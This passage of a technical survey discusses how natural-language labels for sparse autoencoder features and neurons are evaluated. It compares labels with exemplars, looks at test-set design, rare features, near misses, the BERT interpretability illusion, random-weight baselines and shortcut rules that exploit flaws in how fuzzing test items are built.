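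Adding this evidence to top and bottom images improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, by at most 1.8 points. The evidence is also noisy. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the network, the feature moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time.

### Is it the words or the evidence?

The text in this comparison came from top images only, so the best image conditions used more evidence. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with 200 NABirds features. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra the same evidence either as images or as a sentence the model had written after seeing those images.

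| Evidence | As one sentence | As images |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| All images | 67.1 | 72.9 |

The sentence based only on top images did about as well as the images themselves. With all the evidence, the gap grew to 5.8 points because the images became more useful while the sentence stopped improving. Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited amount of information a concise sentence can hold.

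A sentence based on top and bottom images (67.3) also did better than the top images shown directly (63.4). Including bottom images for contrast mattered more here than the choice between words and pictures. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of about 3 points, so this difference is suggestive, and the small gaps in the first two rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

The sample of features matters even more. In another of their experiments, top images scored 70.6 percent on 200 features from the same collection and network. Scores from different runs are therefore hard to compare, and it is safest to compare conditions within one table.

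The instructions also required the text to be exactly one concise sentence, so the experiment shows only how much one sentence can convey. A paragraph that listed the main confusions and how to avoid them might have closed some of the gap.

### What gets lost in a label

Labels for text features also improved little with more examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the model that wrote the labels received 10, 20, 40 or 60 examples, and typical fuzzing and detection scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.76. The researchers say that the benefit of more examples seems to level off, at least for the model they used. The choice of examples made more difference than the number, and labels scored better when the examples covered the whole range of activations than when they came only from the strongest activations.

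A label can also be too narrow because it was written from too narrow a set of examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model to generate texts that activate a given feature, then has a language model write labels from 16 of these texts. Detection with these labels accepted only 38 percent of the held-out passages on which the feature fires, against 71 percent for labels based on a comparison set of examples. The labels also rejected more of the non-activating passages, so they were too narrow rather than generally inaccurate. An observer who read the 16 texts directly might well form the same narrow view of the feature.

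A verbal label sometimes omits the token that activates the feature. One feature that Anthropic studied fires on "of" in the context of colours. An automatic tool labelled it "Color, shade, hue, tint, pigment", which the researchers call directionally useful. A simulator with this label might do well at detection, because it would look for passages about colour, but it would pick the wrong word, marking "red" instead of "of". A few exemplars with the active token marked would prevent this mistake.

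The choice of label depends on what its writer is trying to preserve. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* makes this explicit by choosing the description $d$ that has the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplar set $E$:

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term favours descriptions that people would probably give for these images. The second penalises descriptions that are likely for any images, such as "objects". This leads to specific labels like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". But the score measures only how well a description fits the exemplars, and an observer also needs to know about everything else that activates the neuron.

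Many labels are partly lists of examples. One label in *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes words related to taming or domesticating, then gives examples including "tame", "taming", "domesticate" and "Wild West tamed". Such a label gives a simulator a general rule and a few cases to calibrate it. Comparisons between labels and examples should therefore report how much quoted material the labels contain.

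### Simulators that learn from exemplars

An observer can do more with exemplars than read them in a prompt. For example, Neuron to Graph stores word patterns from exemplars, which in effect makes it a simulator built from exemplars alone.

A language model could also be trained to predict activations. Transluce trained a simulator that reads labels. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains a model to report SAE activations from a prompt that names a token, a layer and the feature's index number, with no label or exemplars. The model must therefore learn about each feature in training, and an index gives it no information about a feature that wasn't in the training data. In an experiment on generalising across features, the prompt uses the feature's label instead of the index. A label can work for a new feature because the model has already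 learned what its words mean. Exemplars could work too, but they would make the prompt longer.

Some comparisons change both the observer and the evidence. In *C2R* (2026), human annotators read a feature's activating samples and then judge unseen ones, while a language model judges the unseen samples from a description that another model wrote. If the humans do better, it could be because people are better at the task or because samples are better evidence than descriptions. Giving the model the activating samples instead of the description would show which explanation is right.

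### What a label can do that examples can't

Labels are much shorter than examples. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues let some observers look up 15 SAE features at each of 32 tokens, or 480 in all. Labels of about seven tokens each would take about 3,400 tokens. Four 32-token examples per feature would take more than 61,000, and an observer would have to work out the pattern in each of the 480 sets of examples before starting on the question.

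Labels also make features searchable. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has features for deception can look for the word in millions of labels. Searching exemplars for the word finds passages that contain it, including many where the feature fires on something else, and misses stories about deceit that never use it. Embeddings could help find these stories, but the results of example embedding scoring suggest that embeddings would often match the topic and not the feature. However, a label search returns every feature with the same label, such as McCann's 101 features for "plural nouns", and exemplars are then useful for choosing among them.

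Finally, other people can test a label. If the label is "the word 'stop'", the feature should fire on "bus stop", and anyone can run that phrase through the network to check. Four passages containing "don't stop" don't settle whether it should. One reader may conclude that the feature responds to "stop" and another that it responds to encouragement, and nobody else can test either idea unless it is written down.

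*SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations for a feature, test them against the SAE over many rounds and refine them. This suits features that respond to more than one pattern, which a single fixed label would not fully describe. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses examples as evidence against labels. A language model reads a proposed label together with passages in which the most active words are marked. It is instructed to be wary of vague labels such as "things" or "important words" and to reject features whose marked words have unrelated meanings. A list of terms is acceptable only if all of them describe one property.

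## Which held-out inputs should the observer be tested on?

An observer's score depends on the held-out inputs it judges as well as the evidence it works from. The same model using the same label can score close to 100 percent on one set of inputs and no better than guessing on another.

### Strong and weak activations

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares labels written for the same features from different parts of the activation range, and tests every label on passages from all ten deciles. Labels written from only the strongest passages were more specific, so they were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the activating ones, especially in the weakest deciles. Labels written from the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but their accuracy fell less.

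For one feature, a label written from the passages that activated it most strongly was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label written from the whole range of activations also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television show. The broader label scored 0.93 on detection, and the narrower one scored 0.74. Testing only on the strongest passages would have hidden this difference, because the narrower label describes those passages well.

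Sampling from the whole range of activations can also produce a worse label. For another feature, it led to a vague label about words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession or quantity, which scored 0.54 on detection. The label written from the strongest passages was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89. Half of the test passages activated the feature, so the food label must have fit at least 78 percent of those, even if it made no errors on the other half. The passages that activated the feature weakly were therefore mostly about food too, and the model that wrote the vague label missed the pattern in its mixed sample.

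### Several meanings under one average

When a feature has unrelated triggers, a label that describes only one of them can still score fairly well. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. Suppose the two are equally common and the label mentions only Socrates. Given 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, an observer using the label would correctly classify about 50 of the activating passages and all of the non-activating ones, for an accuracy of about 75 percent.

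Suppose a feature has two meanings, and its label covers only one of them, Socrates. On a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the label scores 75 percent if Socrates accounts for half of the activations and the label rejects every non-activating passage. That is about the typical score for a feature in the larger Gemma SAE. A label that covers every activation but wrongly accepts half of the non-activating passages would also score 75 percent. Reporting the two error rates separately distinguishes these labels. If Socrates accounts for 90 percent of the activations, the first label's score rises to 95 percent, although it still omits the other meaning. Grouping the activating passages by topic and scoring each group would reveal the omission.

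Random sampling can hide an observer's failure to understand a feature. Zhang and Wang's feature fires on about 0.01 percent of tokens, so a small random test set will probably contain no activating passage. In that case, an observer who always answers no gets a perfect score with any label. If a feature fires almost everywhere, the test set will probably contain no non-activating passages to catch false alarms.

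To address this, they divide each feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation and show the observer one input from each group. The observer ranks the three using only the label, and an answer counts only if the whole order is right, so guessing succeeds one time in six. To check the method, they reversed the high and medium activations of 80 synthetic features. The ranking test scored the correct label above the reversed one for all 80 features, while yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no scores were unlikely to detect the reversal because medium and high activations both count as yes. The label that omits Los Angeles would score lower on the ranking test, but the score alone would not show what was missing.

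Averaging over features can also hide problems. Zhang and Wang examined SAEs with between 4,000 and 128,000 features, and the ten features that fired most often typically supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input. A plain average gives each of these ten no more weight than a feature that hardly ever fires. Observers did slightly worse on the features that a researcher will meet most often. Across more than 600 SAEs, they ranked the inputs correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1 percent for the others.

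### Rare features and false alarms

When a feature is rare, most of the ordinary passages an observer accepts are false alarms (see Section 3). If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, and an observer recognises 90 percent of activating passages and rejects 95 percent of the others, the observer's balanced accuracy is 92.5 percent, which would be an excellent detection score. But in 10,000 passages of ordinary text, the observer will make about 500 false alarms for an expected 0.9 hits, so its precision is under 0.2 percent.

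If $\pi$ is the share of passages that activate the feature, $r$ the observer's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to the same observer.

| Share of activating passages | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 15.4% |
| 0.01% | 92.5% | 0.18% |

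Better recall would hardly help, because even if the observer caught every activating passage, its precision in ordinary text would be only 0.2 percent. To reach 50 percent precision, it would have to cut its false alarms from one in 20 non-activating passages to about one in 11,000. Confirming that rate would take more than 30,000 random passages without a false alarm. At the detection prices in Section 3, that test would cost about $2 per feature, or $2 million for a million features.

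A precision of 0.18 percent is still 18 times better than picking passages at random, so the label would help someone searching a large collection for activating passages. But the label would not justify concluding that the feature fires on any particular passage the observer accepts.

### Near misses

Random non-activating passages also make the test too easy, because they usually have nothing to do with the label. This is why the label "the word 'stop'" got a nearly perfect score in Section 3, although the feature fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". If every non-activating passage contains some other use of "stop", an observer with the same label predicts that the feature fires on all of them, and its balanced accuracy drops to 50 percent.

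One way to find such near misses is to select non-activating sentences that are similar to activating ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* because close negatives are better at proving a label wrong. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings, and they break each label into components that a language model refines step by step.

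EleutherAI's researchers suggest using passages that activate features whose directions in the network are similar to the tested feature's, but these passages are not always hard cases. Zhang and Wang describe two features of a small language model whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. One fires on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In their sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. An observer with the label "the word 'the'" would easily reject passages with "whose", and the test would not show whether the feature fires on every "the". About a fifth of feature pairs with similar directions fired in largely separate places.

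The choice of near miss depends on what the label is meant to cover. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature for a grammatical property should keep responding to that property when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not respond once that word is replaced. For "plural nouns", a suitable near miss would be the original sentence with its noun made singular, and a suitable positive would be a sentence with a different plural noun.

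Near misses should have their own score, because they are not typical of ordinary text either. A label that fails on all of them may still be useful if they are rare. They are common for the "stop" label. Section 2 assumed that only one "stop" in 20 follows "don't" or "can't", which gives the label a precision of 5 percent in ordinary text.

### The interpretability illusion

Held-out passages usually come from the same corpus as the passages that suggested the label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed why this is risky. The researchers ran the language model BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. Then they looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that most strongly activated a given neuron.

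On the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. A label written from any one corpus could easily pass a test on fresh sentences from that corpus and fail on sentences from the other two.

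Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets and 14 percent of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern changed with the corpus, and neurons had 2.5 different patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets for randomly chosen directions in the network's internal state, about the same rate as for neurons.

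Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the internal space, so the sentences that score highest on a neuron come from a different region for each corpus. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The top ten are therefore likely to share a topic even if the neuron doesn't represent it. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns much more readily than others.

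Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers sorted each corpus's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs in any single corpus but only 1.9 percent in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which are zero on most inputs, whereas a BERT neuron takes some value on every sentence.

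The choice of corpus still matters for SAEs, though. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares the ten features with the best simulation scores on each of two general text collections, the Pile and C4. The two sets overlapped less than two random sets of ten would. A feature that scores well on general text and badly on computer code may be specialised, but that explanation is much less likely when the two collections are so similar.

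The corpus also determines which features researchers can test. EleutherAI's researchers ran an SAE with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text. About 15 percent of the features never fired, and about 15 percent more fired 200 times or fewer. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1 percent never fired. If a study drops the silent features, its average score describes only the features that fired on its corpus.

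### Passages written to fit the label

An experimenter can have a language model write passages that fit the label, instead of searching a corpus for them, and then check whether the feature fires. Huang and colleagues did this for neurons, and CoSy, a 2024 method by Kopf and colleagues, uses generated images to test labels for neurons in image networks. The label implies that the feature should fire on these inputs, so no observer has to predict its activations.

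*SAEExplainer* describes a feature that the public website Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, which responds to code in the programming language Dart. Texts written from a label that named Dart and some typical terms activated it strongly. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both wrong labels are plausible summaries of the passages that activate the features, so a test on those passages may not expose the errors.

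Testing on texts written from a label measures the label's precision but reveals little about its recall. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" would pass because every text written from it would activate the neuron, but it omits "can't stop", which also activates the neuron. A failure is also ambiguous, because the label may be wrong or the feature may not respond to everything it seems to represent.

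The test by Tian and colleagues, mentioned in Section 5, uses no label, so a bad label cannot cause a low sensitivity score. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads 15 short passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When the researchers added an automatic label to the prompt in early experiments, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

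In an SAE with about a million features, most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad passages, the researchers had people compare them blind with the features' real examples. People rated 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it.

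Low sensitivity matters when someone relies on a feature to find every case of something. A feature that appears to detect harmful requests may fire on only some of them. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some inputs because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a "math" feature may not fire on algebra because there is a separate "algebra" feature. An ordinary detection test is unlikely to reveal this, because its activating passages are all ones on which the feature fired, and random negatives will rarely include the algebra passages the feature missed.

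This may be why the two kinds of test give conflicting results for larger SAEs. Detection scores in SAEBench generally rose with the number of features, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 at a million. Their averages exclude features that were too rare or that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. At the largest size, these made up 79 percent of the features.

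Generated passages can also fail because the generator isn't good enough. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, the generated texts did not activate the intended feature at all for 11 percent of 512 features, and rare features tended to be harder. A low score on generated text is therefore weaker evidence when the feature is rare, unless someone checks the passages, as Tian and colleagues did for common features.

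### Searching for counterexamples

Besides measuring how often a label fails on random passages, researchers can search for inputs that make it fail. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, searched for counterexamples to the claim that some SAE features represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and choosing the features whose activations differ most. But step-by-step solutions also contain many typical words, such as "wait" and "let".

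The study tested the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. The researchers identified the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded, depending on the combination. The researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and counted each feature's strongest response, which makes a response easier to find.

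For features that did not respond, a language model guessed what the feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexamples. Some imitated the style of reasoning without containing any, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay". Others paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature no longer fired. No feature in the study met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

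Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. In their simplified model, the network's state during reasoning has a fixed part along one direction, which stands for a cue such as "wait", and a variable part of strength $b$ spread over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of its activations. The share of the variable part that it recovers is on average at most

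$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

If $u$ is 1, the limit is about 48 percent. If the same variation is spread over nine times as many directions, $u$ is 3 and the limit is 0.3 percent. The cue loses much less because it is concentrated in one direction. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the model is a good reason for any test of such a feature to include passages that have the cue without the behaviour.

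The criteria were strict, since a feature counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if no change of wording affected it. A feature that fails them may still be interpretable. An observer given the label "words such as 'wait' that often accompany reasoning" might have predicted many of the activations that counted against the label "reasoning". Almost any label will fail on some text if the search for counterexamples is long enough, so the label should also be tested on natural text to measure how often it fails.

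### How much the settings move the score

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compares the effect of test settings with the effect of SAE design. For two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, it varies the corpus, the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. It also compares three SAE designs.

For every score on both models, the settings together accounted for more of the variation than SAE design did. On Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7 percent. On Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50 percent of the variation in detection scores, and the design for 11 percent. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, in simulation scores, but the same two designs had almost the same fuzzing scores.

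These figures describe variation in the scores of individual features. Much of that noise cancels out in an average over hundreds of features, so a researcher who tests two SAEs with the same settings can still detect a small difference. Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus, so an improvement of 0.1 over an earlier paper's score may come only from a difference in text.

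Repeating a test is an easy way to find out how stable it is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends scoring the features on several random draws. If less than half of the variation in scores comes from differences between features that persist across draws, the scores for single features are unreliable. If the top-scoring features in two draws overlap less than twice as often as chance would predict, the scores are a poor basis for selecting features. Comparing labels across draws can't replace these checks, because the labels stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

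In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran the SAEBench measures on the same SAE with different random seeds and checked whether they could distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Two measures based on changing a model's internal state failed several checks, and Chanin advises against using them at all.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also proposes that every paper report its corpus, the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the labels and at least one measure of stability. The list does not include the choice of non-activating passages, although that choice alone can move the score for a label like "the word 'stop'" from nearly perfect to chance.

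## Which baselines must a score beat?

A score needs comparisons on the same inputs, and different comparisons rule out different ways of scoring well without a good label. For example, Chen found a rule that scores 0.98 on a large public collection of fuzzing results without using the label. A fuzzing score of 0.84 on the same passages looks much worse beside that result.

### Guessing and shuffled labels

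Guessing scores 0.5 on balanced accuracy and AUROC, and 0 on a correlation. Its score on plain accuracy depends on the mix of passages (see Section 3). Scoring above chance rules out luck but not other explanations for the score.

A shuffled label is a more useful control. The tester gives the simulator another feature's label, keeps the passages the same and scores the predictions again. If the score barely drops, most of it came from something other than the label. Chen ran this control on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI labelled in 2023. The main simulator was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev's average simulation score was 0.197 with the right labels and 0.017 with shuffled ones. Two open models of the same type scored 0.012 and 0.000 with the right labels, no better than with shuffled ones.

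The label of a randomly chosen feature is a lenient control, because that feature usually responds to something unrelated. A label as common as "plural nouns" would pass this control on many features. Using the label of a similar feature makes the control harder to pass.

### Word look-up tables

Many features respond mostly to particular words, so OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-4's labels with a table that, as Atkinson and Feucht describe, stores a neuron's average activation on each token. A program predicts activations on new text by looking up each token and ignoring the rest of the sentence. OpenAI's researchers also had GPT-4 write labels from the table's top entries.

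The table can do fairly well even on a neuron that depends on context. Suppose a neuron is either on or off and fires on a fraction $q$ of the uses of one rare word. The table predicts the same value for every use of the word, so its recall is 1, its precision is $q$, and its correlation is about $\sqrt{q}$ by the approximation in Section 2. For example, if a neuron fires on "together" only after "get", and a quarter of the uses of "together" follow "get", the table scores about 0.5 without using the context. The label "the word 'together'" gets the same score, and only a label that mentions "get" can do better.

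A label that can't beat the table adds no useful information about context. It may still be more useful to a person, since it is only a few words long and the table holds thousands of measured values.

### Networks with random weights

A label can predict a feature well even if the feature reflects nothing that the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared several versions of each model:

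- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
- the model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread, either with or without its original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input);
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. In the largest model, fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in the smallest models.

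The noise control suggests that random networks do so well because they still turn the same word into similar numbers each time, a regularity that the noise removes. Heap and colleagues list features of random networks that fire on "trainers", "papers" and "small". These features are predictable, so their labels can get high scores, but the pattern comes from the text.

They also give a mathematical reason why random weights might preserve such patterns. Suppose a word's representation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zero quantities, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

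$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

This has the same form with different directions, so an SAE may recover much the same $z$. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, and the researchers leave open whether these preserve or strengthen the structure.

Another measure did separate the networks. Let $p_w$ be the share of a feature's total activation on its exemplars that falls on token $w$. The entropy

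$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while in random networks it tended to stay lower. Some features of trained networks had both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, and these are better candidates for learned concepts. Entropy is a crude guide, though. A feature that fires on every plural noun has high entropy, but a word look-up table could still predict it.

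Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One baseline froze the decoder, which holds the SAE's directions, at random directions. Another froze the encoder, which computes the activations, at random values. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder's directions move in training but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features per SAE, then judged 50 activating and 50 random passages for each feature. One fully trained design scored 0.90 on average, and its soft-frozen version scored 0.88.

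Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores don't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They are right, but some of their baselines are more random than others. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. That is large in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire, which is all that the label has to describe. Scores did drop when the researchers randomised the activation patterns themselves by freezing the encoder, with only about 30 percent of the features scoring above 0.7.

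For image networks, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only three of the measures it tests clearly separate the trained SAEs from both baselines.

### Rules that ignore the label

Chen examined how the test items were built, not the network or the SAE. A rule answers the items from details such as the position of the marks, without reading the label or the text.

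Chen's main data came from fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, with 1,001 runs for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 small. In a typical run, a language model had judged 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The software had cut 17-token activating passages around the strongest activation, so the peak was on the centre token in 91.3 percent of them, and the marks almost always covered the centre. For non-activating passages, the software reset its random number generator each time, so the marks fell in the same places on all of a feature's non-activating passages, and almost never on the centre.

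A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels averaged 0.838. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969, because non-activating passages averaged 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked in the passages the models saw, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and inferred which version had run. The marks on activating passages and the number of marks on non-activating ones follow from stored activations. Only the positions of the marks on non-activating passages depend on the inferred code. If these positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the models on 523 of 1,001 runs, which is not a reliable difference. The counting rule doesn't use positions, so it is safer evidence that these items give away their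 answers.

Similar clues appear in other public data. The scores below are balanced accuracies, except in the last row, where they are correlations.

| Data | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Yes if the number of marks differs from that on non-activating passages | 0.981 | 0.794 |
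| EleutherAI's current software | Yes if the 25th token has no mark | 0.978 | none stored |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity on the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma row comes from only 27 runs of 12 features. Its passages had 127 tokens and the peak could be anywhere, so the centre rule scored just 0.552 there, but counting marks still worked. SAEBench's test shows no marks, so these rules cannot be applied to it.

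While rebuilding EleutherAI's items, Chen found another leak. The software uses the same random seed to draw the label writer's examples and the test examples, so the model that writes a feature's label has already seen 10 of the 50 activating test examples. A label that quotes them would have an unfair advantage.

OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. The rule in the last row predicts 1 on every token of those passages and 0 elsewhere, and it beat GPT-4's published predictions on 287 of 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 didn't have the order of the passages, so it can't have used this clue. But the result shows that an observer can reach a competitive score by knowing only which passages are active, not which tokens are responsible.

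### Splitting the score within and between passages

The simulation score can be split to measure how much comes from each kind of knowledge. Let $a_{jt}$ be the true activation on token $t$ of passage $j$, $\bar{a}_j$ the average for that passage and $\bar{a}$ the average over all tokens. Every activation's distance from the overall average has two parts:

$$a_{jt} - \bar{a} = (a_{jt} - \bar{a}_j) + (\bar{a}_j - \bar{a})$$

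The predictions $s_{jt}$ divide in the same way. Multiplying the two expressions and summing over all tokens gives four sums. The two mixed sums are zero, because distances from a passage's own average add up to zero within the passage, and the factor they are multiplied by is constant there. This leaves

$$\sum_{j,t} (a_{jt} - \bar{a})(s_{jt} - \bar{s}) = \sum_{j,t} (a_{jt} - \bar{a}_j)(s_{jt} - \bar{s}_j) + \sum_j n_j (\bar{a}_j - \bar{a})(\bar{s}_j - \bar{s})$$

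where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in passage $j$. The variance divides in the same way. Let $\eta_a^2$ be the share of the activations' variance that lies between passages,

$$\eta_a^2 = \frac{\sum_j n_j(\bar{a}_j - \bar{a})^2}{\sum_{j,t}(a_{jt} - \bar{a})^2}$$

and let $\eta_s^2$ be the same share for the predictions. Dividing the sum of products by the square roots of the two total variances gives the simulation score

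$$\rho = \rho_w\sqrt{1-\eta_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_s^2} + \rho_b\,\eta_a\,\eta_s$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the passage averages, weighted by length. The first term rewards picking the right tokens, and the second rewards picking the right passages.

If a rule predicts one value for a whole passage, its predictions don't vary within passages, so $\eta_s = 1$ and the first term is zero. Its score is $\rho_b\,\eta_a$, which is at most $\eta_a$. It reaches this limit if it predicts every passage's true average.

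Suppose one passage of four tokens has activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and another has only zeros. The overall average is 1 and the total squared distance from it is 56. Differences between the passage averages account for 8 of that. A rule that makes the same prediction for every token in a passage can therefore reach a correlation of at most $\sqrt{8/56} \approx 0.38$. Predicting 1 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second reaches this limit.

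On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, the limit averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. Jev also beat GPT-4, by 0.037, of which about 0.027 came from the between-passage term and 0.010 from the within-passage term. Jev's lead disappeared when Chen used a rank correlation instead. So Jev was mostly better at judging how active whole passages were, which is less impressive than the raw scores suggest.

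### A limit on what the marks can reveal

There is a similar limit for fuzzing. Suppose a rule sees only the marks. Let $p_+(m)$ be the share of activating passages that have the pattern of marks $m$, and $p_-(m)$ the share of non-activating ones. If the rule answers yes to pattern $m$ with probability $g(m)$, its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_m g(m)\,[p_+(m) - p_-(m)]\right)$$

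The sum is largest when the rule answers yes to exactly those patterns that are more common on activating passages. No rule based on marks can therefore score more than

$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + TV), \qquad TV = \sum_m \max\left(p_+(m) - p_-(m),\, 0\right)$$

$TV$, the total variation distance, is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups share no pattern. In EleutherAI's current software, every non-activating passage has a mark on the 25th token, compared with 4.3 percent of activating passages. For a rule that uses only this token, $TV$ is 0.957 and the limit is 0.978, which is what Chen's rule scored.

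A rule that uses only the pattern of marks scores 0.5 if activating and non-activating passages have the same distribution of patterns. A tester can match the distributions by giving each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test that uses it.

### Did the simulators use the shortcuts?

The centre mark offered a shortcut, but Chen found little sign that the language models used it. Among the stored items for 50 features, each of three models had 16 on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Eleven were activating passages with no mark on the centre, and the models correctly accepted nine, nine and ten of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a mark there, and all three models correctly rejected them. Sixteen items are few, and the models scored somewhat better on features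 where counting marks also worked well (a rank correlation of about 0.3), so Chen regards the use of the mark count as unsettled.

Training a simulator is riskier because the simulator can learn to score well without labels. Chen trained a small model on the cropped passages to predict which tokens a feature fires on, and it scored 0.526 on new features. An identical model trained without labels scored 0.438, or 83 percent as much. The model trained with labels scored 0.193 on uncropped passages. It kept only 31 percent of its score when given shuffled labels, but that result overstates the label's importance, because a wrong label can make a simulator do worse than no label would. Anyone who trains a simulator should therefore also train one without labels.

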